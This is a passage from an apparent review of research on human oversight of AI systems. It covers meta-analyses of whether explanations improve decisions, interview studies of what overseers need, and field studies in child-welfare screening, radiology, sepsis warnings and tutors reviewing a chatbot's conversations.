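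Haag tripled the number of articles to 27, covering 33 studies. Haag accepted only experiments in which different people worked with and without explanations, each decision was either right or wrong, and the explanation was available during the task. These rules excluded most of the literature. Of 235 articles that had measured people's performance with the common kinds of explanation, 82 had no comparison group that worked alone or saw only the AI's answer. Rong and colleagues warn against such designs because, if researchers compare explanations only with each other, one will always come out best, even if none helps.

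| Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI-only support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

About 4,600 people took part in the first comparison and 7,700 in the second. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, as in the loan example, AI with explanations raises accuracy by about five points over no help, but the explanations add less than one point over the AI's answer alone. If scores also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person given explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person given only the AI's answer about 53 times in 100.

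Haag checked whether a few unusual results had produced these averages. In the comparison with AI-only support, five of the 68 results accounted for most of the variation between studies, and removing them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10. The small average therefore does not seem to come from large benefits in some studies cancelling large harms in others, at least for overall accuracy.

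Even the figure of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias on a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers problems such as flawed assignment to groups, excluding participants afterwards and selective reporting. The benefit of explanations rose with the risk of bias, from 0.05 in low-risk studies to 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, so the last figure is rough. But when Haag removed them, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Haag had also been lenient, rating a study as low risk if its only fault was that the researchers had not published their plan in advance.

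The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The intervals for the last two are wide, so there could still be a modest difference. Haag suggests that how well an explanation suits the task matters more than its type. For example, a counterfactual might help someone exploring how a system behaves but only slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly. This fits the maze experiments, in which a drawn path helped people but a written one did not.

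### Whether people and AI do better together

An organisation that has a person check an AI presumably hopes that the pair will outperform either one alone. To test this, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for experiments that scored people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. They found 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023, with 106 experiments and 370 results.

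People helped by an AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). If only accuracy mattered, it would usually have been better to leave the decision to the better one.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same design for different tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people with the AI's help with 69%. For photographs of birds, people reached 81%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%. The team suspects that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust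 the AI. If so, this is a problem for oversight, because organisations have most reason to adopt a program where it outperforms their staff, which is where checking by staff tends to make the results worse.

Explanations made no significant difference to the shortfall against the better of the two, which was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without them. This is weaker evidence than Haag's, because it largely compares studies that used explanations with other studies that did not. Still, both analyses support the same conclusion.

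Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should put less effort into explanations and more into dividing the work between people and AI. Only three of the 106 experiments had divided it in advance. In one, a program classified the images on which its estimated accuracy was higher than a person's and left the rest to people. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the program alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that average accuracy is not the only reason to keep a person involved. A radiologist who slightly lowers a program's accuracy but catches its rare, disastrous mistakes may well be worth having.

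Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore had AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. By October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, very few of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested the AI alone. An AI model from another developer reviewed the data from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

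In this newer analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This does not contradict Haag's result, because a gain over people working alone includes the benefit of the AI's answer, and the studies with explanations may have had better AI systems or more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and treat these results as ideas for future experiments.

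### Whether people had a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 analysis is too pessimistic about people. They re-examined its 74 studies and found that the typical one consisted of a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 included a condition in which participants learned whether their decisions had been right.

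Feedback could plausibly change how useful an explanation is. A loan officer who sees the outcomes might notice that the program is often wrong when it gives length of employment as its main reason, and start to question those recommendations. Without the outcomes, the officer cannot learn this, and the explanations may only make each recommendation sound reasonable.

The results fit this account. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 (interval 0.11 to 0.48). When they had both, it tended to do better, by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

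This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 24 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback. None of the studies randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to go without it, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis while accounting for each of the other factors in the 2024 data, one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. They say that the evidence is correlational and that new experiments are needed.

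The ten include experiments by Bansal and colleagues, which also give some reason for caution. Participants got feedback, yet explanations did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues also designed the experiments so that people and the AI were about equally accurate, which makes it easier for a combination to beat both, whether or not anyone learns from feedback.

If Berger and colleagues are right, many overseers are in the less favourable position, because they learn late or never whether their decisions were correct. An employer could partly make up for this by having staff practise with the program on old cases whose outcomes are known, but these studies did not test such practice in workplaces.

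### Whether participants had enough information

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have found the best choice from the information provided. That person would need to know the possible outcomes, the available choices, how the researchers will score each choice, and enough to work out how likely each outcome is.

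They illustrate this with an imagined study in which an AI predicts flight delays and people decide whether to book. In a simplified version, the AI correctly identifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. Participants know this, and they lose 50 cents if they book a late flight or pass up a punctual one. The AI now predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, the chance of a delay is 80%, and the participant should not book. But if only one flight in ten is late, the chance is

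(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

and the participant should book despite the prediction. The researchers never say how often flights are late, so nobody can work out which choice is better. If they then report that people relied on the AI too much or too little, they are partly scoring people's guesses about a number that they kept to themselves.

Hullman and colleagues applied their standard to 46 published studies of decisions made with AI and found it relevant to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions, but only 10 had given participants enough information in at least one condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged participants by a different rule from the one used to pay them.

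The objection does not affect the comparison between groups, so it gives no reason to doubt Haag's 0.09. If researchers assign people at random and those with explanations make more correct decisions, the explanations caused the improvement, whatever participants knew. But the objection does weaken the common conclusion that people who accept a wrong answer are careless or too trusting, since accepting it may have been their best choice given what they knew.

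Overseers can face the same problem at work. A clinician who knows only that a program is "90% accurate" cannot tell how much a warning means. The clinician also needs the hospital to say how often the program's warnings are right among its own patients. That figure may well be more useful than an explanation of each warning, and is usually much easier to produce.

### What an average hides

People in the studies behind Haag's average did very different tasks, including judging the fat in a meal, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, classifying beer reviews and deciding whether a borrower would repay. An average over such tasks is a reasonable starting guess for a new one, but a hospital cannot use it to determine whether explanations will help its radiologists. Berger and colleagues also found that all 370 results in the 2024 analysis came from laboratory or online studies, and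 none from field experiments.

The technology tested is also dated. In 65 of those 370 results, the AI was a simulation controlled by the researchers. Haag searched for studies of feature attributions, counterfactuals and example-based explanations, so the figure of 0.09 is poor evidence about the written arguments that language models now produce. Such arguments helped students in a small law-school experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

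Haag pooled only overall accuracy, which is a more serious limitation for oversight because overall accuracy can hide a change in overreliance. Measuring that change would require pooling the cases where the AI was wrong separately from those where it was right, and many articles do not report enough detail for that. Overall accuracy also does not measure how much time people spend, how confident they are or what they learn for later cases.

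These analyses also provide little evidence about auditors, who look for faults in a whole system. Rong and colleagues list some studies of tasks closer to auditing, but the results vary widely. In one, people who had explanations detected biased decisions with 88.9% accuracy and could describe the bias 66.7% of the time. In another, people found only about half of the problems. The studies are too few and too different for an average to mean much.

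## What overseers say they need in interviews and workshops

In interviews and workshops, researchers ask people who build, use or check AI systems what they want to know. This can uncover needs that no experiment has tested, because in most experiments on explanation, researchers decide what participants will see and then measure whether it helps. But interview and workshop studies are usually small, and they can't show whether having that information would improve anyone's decisions.

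### Questions that designers hear from users

For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers and user researchers at IBM who worked on AI products, including tools for doctors and supply-chain managers. Before the interviews, they drew up a bank of questions that existing explanation methods could answer, such as why a system made a prediction or what would have changed it, and added questions about a system's training data, output and performance. Each participant listed questions that users ask about the AI, then said which questions in the bank came up.

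The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the question bank's categories. The team set aside 22 of the other 46 because they did not apply to AI products in general ("what is the summary of the article?"). The remaining 24 included questions about how the system would change over time, what a term meant, and what had happened to other people who used it. The figure of 124 overstates how many questions explanation methods could answer, because no method can compute where the training data came from, and a developer has to document it.

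Designers ranked explanations of single decisions near the top. Users mostly wanted them after a surprise, so they were asking why the system had not done what they expected. One designer said that highlighting the keywords behind a prediction could not explain an error. Another complained that LIME might show that a pair of jeans was predicted not to sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

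Users also wanted reasons they could act on. If a supply-chain program predicts a late delivery because of a storm, the manager can do nothing, but if the cause is minor, a phone call may fix the problem. Questions about performance ranked surprisingly low. Designers dismissed confidence scores because users could not tell what to do with them. They thought it was more useful to explain what kinds of mistakes a system makes and whether it is good enough for a particular purpose.

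This evidence is second-hand, since the designers were reporting what their users wanted, and they all worked for one company. They noticed that users in quality-control roles, whose work is closest to overseers', particularly needed to understand the training data and the model's overall logic. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) later turned the question bank into a procedure in which a product team starts from users' questions and picks techniques that answer them.

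### Explanations made for engineers

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) studied who was using explanations in practice. They interviewed roughly 30 people from some 20 organisations about how they used explanations. They also interviewed roughly 20 data scientists whose teams did not use them yet.

One study found that explanations were mostly used by engineers to debug models they had built. Of the eight uses it lists, five were for engineers, and the other three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. The most common method was feature attribution, usually with Shapley values. No one reported deploying global explanations, which are the kind auditors most need.

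Interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to anyone else. Some explanations took too long to compute, some risked leaking private data, and counterfactuals could describe people who could not exist. Explanations also often disagreed with the judgement of domain experts, which organisations tended to treat as the truth. Some organisations had an expert vet each explanation before users saw it. This would catch nonsensical explanations, but it could also remove ones that correctly revealed unusual model behaviour.

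Bhatt and colleagues add executives and domain experts to the stakeholders in DARPA's scheme (developers, end users and regulators). Executives want explanations to help live up to the company's published principles, and domain experts often have the job of auditing a model's behaviour. One researcher said that explainability sometimes became a checkbox for executives.

The data scientists without explanation tools wanted help with much more than single outputs. Several worried about drift, which happens when the cases a model receives gradually stop resembling the ones it learned from. For example, a lender's model that learned from salaried applicants might now receive many applications from freelancers. The data scientists wanted an alert when this happened, and one organisation wanted to know whether the model relied on the drifting inputs. Financial firms also had to audit every model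 internally, and wanted to test whether small changes to an input caused suspiciously large changes in the output.

### Experts who misread the charts

If engineers are the main audience for explanations, they should at least be able to use them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They interviewed six data scientists about problems they commonly met at work, then built those problems into a census dataset on incomes. They gave the dataset to 11 other data scientists, along with a trained model and a popular explanation tool. Six of the 11 had an additive model with its graphs, and five had SHAP charts.

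One of the six problems was a careless way of filling in missing values. The researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, so the model's predictions jumped at exactly 38. The jump was clearly visible on the graph, but only four of the 11 participants expressed doubt about it. One of the others noted that age 38 seemed to have the strongest effect on income, admitted not knowing why, and concluded that it "makes sense". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

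The team then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not. Those who had the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who had SHAP, which gives some support to Rudin's case for readable models.

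Several of the 11 trusted the tools because other people did. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

### What colleagues did with the advice

An overseer may also need information that is not in the model. For *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues held workshops where 21 people from eight technology companies discussed what they would want to know about other users of an AI system. They settled on who had done what with the system, when, and why.

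The team then interviewed 29 people, including salespeople, security analysts, designers and data scientists. Many said an explanation of the algorithm was not enough, because the data left out things such as a client's loyalties or internal projects. The head of a security team said analysts often ignore even a good recommendation, because acting on it might disrupt something elsewhere and "you don't know what the machine doesn't know".

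Each interviewee also played a salesperson pricing software. An AI recommended $100 and listed the factors behind it, and interviewees proposed an average price of $110.70. They then saw whether three colleagues had accepted the AI's advice, what reasons they gave, and whether each had made the sale. Twenty-six of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell to $73.80. The prices also moved much closer together, with the standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80.

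The interviewees clearly used the information, but the client was imaginary, so we can't tell whether the lower prices were better. They may have learned about the market or copied their colleagues. Ehsan and colleagues recognise that people tend to follow the majority or the most senior person. In a benefits office, a note that the program misreads a certain form could save every caseworker from the same mistake. But a display showing that nine colleagues accepted the program's score might discourage a tenth from checking it.

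### Overseers who went back to doing the task

Most participants in these studies built AI systems or used advice from them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, instead gave people an oversight job and asked what would help them do it. Twelve people from computer science and psychology, all with grading experience, took part in four workshops. They had 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

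Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon saw that they could not finish and that the AI was saving them no effort. Some felt frustrated, bored or useless. One blamed the layout, which looked like an ordinary pile of exams and brought back old habits.

Participants then thought of ways to check only some of the answers, each of which would catch different errors. People who look only at answers with full marks can find marks the AI should not have given, but not marks it wrongly withheld. One participant who did this felt bad about only ever taking points away. Another concentrated on students who had narrowly failed, and found the work more satisfying because a correction could save someone from failing unfairly. If an employer leaves this choice to the overseer, the overseer also decides which mistakes reach students.

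The groups wanted a clear account of their responsibilities, an understanding of the AI's abilities and reasoning, a way to contribute something worthwhile, and contact with other people. They designed screens on paper to meet these needs. Several designs sorted answers by the AI's confidence or highlighted the passages that had decided a grade. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade because it would have led people back to judging every answer. One group separated finding errors from fixing them, for much the same reason. Another added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues.

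Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on what makes work satisfying, and produced 12 points for designers to consider. Removing the accept button is probably the most original, since most experiments on explanation require the case-by-case verdicts that these participants wanted to avoid. But the participants were aged 20 to 32, had little or no experience of using AI to grade, and worked without serious time pressure or consequences for students.

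### What oversight requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, March 2026) describes the oversight job more generally, in a framework written after a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. It defines human oversight as deliberate activity aimed at sufficiently reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

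"Deliberate" oversight means that an organisation has to assign people to the job and train them. A nurse who happens to notice a program's mistake is helpful, but the hospital can't rely on that as oversight.

Overseers can reduce harm by taking over when a system fails, finding and correcting its errors, or working with it so well that together they do better than either would alone. Correcting errors requires that the errors be detectable, that overseers be able to identify them, and that the available interventions work. Suppose a bank's program counts a debt that an applicant has already repaid. If the loan officer's screen does not list the debts, the error is undetectable. If it lists them but the officer has 20 seconds per file, the officer will probably miss it. And if the refusal letter has already gone out, correcting the record may come too late for the applicant to buy the house.

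Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. Explanations can help with this, as can system logs, uncertainty estimates and alerts about unusual behaviour. To intervene, overseers need authority, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible at that moment, none of which an explanation can supply. If an organisation gives people responsibility without the means to act, they only appear to have control.

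The framework divides oversight into layers, which may involve different people. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects a faulty report on one patient, a developer watches results over weeks and retrains the system if they get worse, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining if the system breaks the rules. The radiologist needs information about the patient's scan, while the developer needs totals and trends.

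Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it out in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that the plan did not divide responsibility clearly enough between its two overseers, so each might leave a problem to the other. This is useful in practice, but it does not show that organisations using the template prevent more harm. The framework also does not independently confirm the earlier studies, because its 20 authors include Liao, Kaur and two members of the team that ran the grading workshops.

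### Overseeing agents

AI agents act as well as advise, so their overseers have more to check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports mid-2025 interviews with 17 software developers, 12 of them at one company, about how they oversaw agents that write code. The developers did much of this work before the agent started, by setting limits on what it could touch, agreeing a plan with it and dividing the job into small pieces. They reviewed the results afterwards, but most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked.

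The developers mostly complained that they lacked information. Some did not know what happened to the data they gave an agent. Others had to review all of its code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed something else. A reliable list of every change would help a lot with that problem, whereas an account of the agent's reasoning would not solve it.

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 62.6% of software practitioners called agents only partly or conditionally transparent, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents could access or do. One respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid watching them constantly, which makes sense if the limits are reliably enforced.

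Managers asked for much the same. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. Of these, 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails of an agent's logic and sources. In interviews, governance staff also wanted an inventory of the agents in use and diagrams of how they depend on each other.

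### Which explanations meet which needs

Five questions come up repeatedly in these studies, though no single study produced the list. The table pairs them with the main kinds of explanation, based on what each kind computes. Researchers have not tested most of these pairings with overseers.

| What the overseer asks | Explanations that can help | Explanations that do not answer it | What else is needed |
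|---|---|---|---|
| Is this output wrong? | Arguments or highlighted evidence that can be checked against the source; readable models, if the fault is in a rule | Feature attributions and counterfactuals alone, since they take the input as given | The original records; error rates on similar cases |
| Is this case outside what the system knows? | Similar past cases, if the display includes how close they are | Feature attributions and counterfactuals, which can look normal for a very unusual case | A warning about unfamiliar inputs; confidence figures that someone has tested |
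| What changed since last week? | Global explanations from both dates, compared | Any explanation of a single output | A log of updates; drift alerts; weekly totals |
| What can I do about it? | Additive and concept bottleneck models, which let a person correct a part; counterfactuals, in part | Heat maps, feature attributions and similar cases | Working controls, authority and time |
| Who else must know? | None | All of them | A named contact; a shared record of problems and decisions |

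Counterfactuals only partly answer the fourth question because they were designed for the person affected by the decision. An applicant who reads "With debts of 5,000, you would have had the loan" knows what to aim for. The loan officer can't pay off the applicant's debts but can correct a record, hold back a letter or send the file to a colleague, and the counterfactual doesn't cover any of these actions.

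The third question is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the bank updates its program and refusals from one district double. Every refused applicant has some debt or a missed payment, so an officer who reads 50 of the explanations may find nothing wrong. A weekly count of refusals by district would show the increase, and the officer could check the update log for a possible cause. Both the count and the log fit the older idea of intelligibility, though neither is an explanation in the sense used in most research on explainable AI.

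### Asking for things that do not help

People can ask for things that don't help them. The data scientists in Kaur's study were confident in charts they had misread. In the grading workshops, some groups wanted to discuss grades with the AI as if it were a colleague. In a study by He and colleagues, people discussed loan decisions with a language model, and those who started with the right answer usually gave it up if the AI disagreed. Several workshop groups also wanted confidence scores. Designers in Liao's study repeatedly dismissed these as hard to act on, and in one of Cohen's experiments the AI's confidence was often very high when its answer was wrong.

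People may also fail to ask for something useful because they have never seen it. Only three of the 170 questions in Liao's study asked how an output would change under other conditions. Few commercial products offered such explanations at the time, and some designers thought of good uses for them once they saw the idea on a card.

Another weakness is that most interviewees worked for technology companies or universities. Hardly any were clinicians or caseworkers, and none of the studies focused on outside auditors or regulators, so the evidence about their needs comes mainly from other people's descriptions.

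Experiments have a weakness too, since they often test questions that overseers did not raise. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain that empirical research on oversight consists largely of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Haag's pooled result, that explanations add very little to the AI's answer, comes from experiments in which people judged one case at a time. It is good evidence against relying on those explanations for those decisions, but the experiments did not test whether a log of updates helps a developer notice a fault, or whether colleagues' notes help a caseworker.

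This reply shows only that a fair test would have to include what overseers ask for, not that it would work. Kaur and colleagues came closest to such a test. They asked data scientists which problems they faced, then tested whether the tools helped others find those problems. Researchers could do the same for overseers by changing a program without warning, giving half of the overseers a log of updates, and counting how many in each group notice the change. The screens from the grading workshops also need a test, since Faas and colleagues did not measure whether people using them would catch more of the AI's mistakes.

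## What field studies show about oversight in working systems

In a field study, researchers watch people use a system in their ordinary jobs, or analyse the decisions they made there. Field studies include much of what experiments leave out, such as supervisors, colleagues, deadlines and months of practice. But most follow a single organisation and have no comparison group, so they are better at showing how oversight succeeds or fails than how often. They also tend to cover organisations willing to let researchers in, which may be better run than most.

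### Staff who overruled wrong scores

Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records to predict whether a child will be removed from home and whether someone will call about the child again. It converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and shows staff the highest one for any child in the case. If a removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

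For a time, a technical fault made the tool read some records as zero and display wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether staff followed wrong scores. They recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions on 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017.

Staff took the tool's scores into account but did not always follow them. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the tool was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among referrals with a correct removal score of 18 or more, they investigated 58% before and 71% afterwards. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose scores were too low and about 30% of the others. The recalculated scores could be wrong too, but visits to the families gave a partly independent check.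 Caseworkers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, and to 15% of the others.

Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated families with these scores less often, but only at the top of the scale.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why staff did so well, but they suggest several reasons. Staff heard the call themselves and had the access and time to read the county's records, which still showed the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They corrected many individual decisions, apparently without discovering that the tool was broken. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. If it had displayed the values it was using, staff might have found the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

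### What hotline staff knew and felt free to do

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the hotline, observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They saw that staff could sensibly overrule a score while knowing little about how the tool worked. In one case the score seemed high because the records included the child's father, but the call screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Repeated calls about a family raise its score, but staff could sometimes tell from phone conversations that two parents in a dispute were reporting each other. In another case the score was low, but staff were worried about a visiting relative the tool did not account for.

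No explanation of the model could have supplied these facts, because the model did not have them. But an explanation could have told staff what to compare the facts with, and many wanted to know which factors the tool used and how much each counted. Administrators had deliberately told them little, fearing that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff therefore made a game of guessing scores, discussed surprising ones, and reran the tool with a family member left out to see what changed. They worked out a good deal this way but also made mistakes. For instance, they believed that adding people to a report raised the score, although the model gave the number of children a negative weight.

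Staff were allowed to overrule the tool but did not always feel free to do so. They knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode the mandatory label, and some said they occasionally accepted a score against their own judgement. They also had to explain each override in writing. The tool's designers had hoped this would encourage reflection and produce useful feedback, but staff found it tedious. Some had stopped giving feedback because the replies mostly explained why the score was right. Auditors need a record of overrides, but keeping one can discourage good overrides if managers seem to want fewer.

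GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that when hotline staff overruled the tool, they also reduced the racial disparities in its recommendations, whether or not they meant to. One worker thought a prison term ten years earlier was irrelevant to a family's present situation.

A randomised trial in another US county gives better evidence about cause and effect. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers who met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families (the trial's total sample was 4,681), the teams could also consult a risk score from 1 to 20. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions and could disregard it. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control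 group.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more high-scoring families. Their notes suggest that the score led them to focus their discussions more on family structure and changes in a family's circumstances, which the score did not capture. The benefits were mostly in complicated cases, including those in which workers had expressed uncertainty.

The trial shows that a risk score can help people who have information the score doesn't include. It is weaker evidence that people improve on the score, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the score alone determined the decision. Grimon and Mills estimate that such a group would have done worse, but that estimate comes from modelling. They also think that working in teams mattered, though the trial did not compare teams with individuals.

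### Radiologists who could look again

Unlike hotline staff, who could check a score against a phone call and a file, radiologists examine the same image as the AI program. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes a ten-month study in a large American teaching hospital, where researchers spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists in three departments make over 1,000 diagnoses. The departments used different AI tools, none of which gave reasons for its results, to help diagnose lung and breast cancer and estimate children's bone age.

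Radiologists in all three departments formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, which often differed. These differences at first made them less certain, because they could not tell what caused them. Only the lung specialists regularly worked through the differences. Radiologists in the other two departments mostly ignored the tool's result or accepted it without much thought.

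The lung tool drew a circle at a precise spot on a CT scan, a stack of thin cross-sections. A radiologist could zoom in on the spot and scroll through the neighbouring slices. A white dot that continued from slice to slice was probably a blood vessel, while one that ended abruptly might be a nodule. The radiologist could also adjust the contrast and check earlier scans to see whether the dot had grown. In one case the tool marked three places that a doctor had not flagged. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

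Lebovitz and colleagues call this interrogating the AI, although the radiologists were actually examining the scan. The tool showed them where to look, and they could then check for themselves whether it was right. Similarly, people in the maze experiments rejected more wrong answers when they could check a highlighted path. The radiologists still had to spend extra time on each disagreement, in a hospital that pressed them to work fast. They were willing to do so because they knew that nodules are easy to miss and thought the tool was good at finding them.

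Lebovitz and colleagues observed how radiologists worked but did not measure whether the lung specialists' final diagnoses were more accurate. The departments also differed in several ways, including the disease, the type of image and the tool. Still, the contrast between them adds to the doubts about cognitive forcing. Radiologists in all three departments committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, but in two of them this did not lead radiologists to consider the tool's result seriously.

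### An unexplained model with people around it

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina built and introduced Sepsis Watch over two and a half years. The program warns staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. The team decided not to explain its model. They argue that an explanation would have added little because experts disagree about how to define sepsis, the recommended treatment is much the same whatever the cause, and doctors routinely use laboratory tests without knowing how they work.

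Doctors can rely on laboratory tests because regulators check them, but rules for medical AI were at an early stage, so the hospital had to provide its own checks. It tested the model on its own patients and gave staff a one-page sheet based on a drug label. The sheet listed the model's accuracy and intended use, warned against using it in intensive care without further testing, and stated that the model gave no reasons for its scores. It also told staff to stop using the model if its performance got worse.

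The working arrangements mattered at least as much. An earlier warning system produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of them. With Sepsis Watch, a specially trained nurse monitored the warnings on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient. Only about one in five high-risk warnings was correct, so someone had to judge each one. The doctor made the diagnosis, and the nurse then tracked whether the patient received every step of the treatment.

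A committee of senior doctors, nurses and technical staff met monthly and could change the procedure, and an outside board monitored safety. The clinical team set targets and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. In Bovens's terms, the developers had to answer to a forum that could impose consequences, even though nobody could explain an individual warning.

The evidence comes from 27 interviews, more than 30 hours of observation and the team's own experience. An independently funded anthropologist did the interviews and observations, but the people reporting the success had also built the system. The team found that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and then adjusted. This suggests that nurses and doctors can learn how far to trust a tool without an explanation. It does not show that patients did better, which the team had registered a separate clinical trial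 to measure.

### Three months of reading a chatbot's conversations

Hotline staff and radiologists used an AI tool to help with a job they had trained for, but people who oversee a chatbot may spend their time reading what it has already told others. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors who did this work for three months on a university statistics course. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

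The course had 159 students, who could discuss exercises with an AI learning assistant. They had 2,493 interactions with it, far too many for the tutors to read as they happened. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymous conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. This makes oversight manageable, but a student may already have learned something wrong by the time a tutor finds the mistake.

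The tutors found the workload tolerable and could do the job in their own way, but they described it as boring and repetitive, and one said it was "like a chore". They also complained, reasonably, that they could not tell whether their comments had any effect. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them change the assistant, so the researchers used them only once, in week nine, to rewrite its instructions. Practice alone did not help much. Only one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery in the third questionnaire than in the second.

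Along with the rewritten instructions, the researchers added five features to the tutors' screens.

| Change | What it did | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | Made the work more interesting, though still repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | Created a sense of community |
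| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Useful, but too infrequent |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Little discussed; one tutor used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student | Helped with specific problems, but students could not reply |
| Rewritten instructions | Changed the assistant to reflect tutors' comments | Tutors wanted this to happen continuously |

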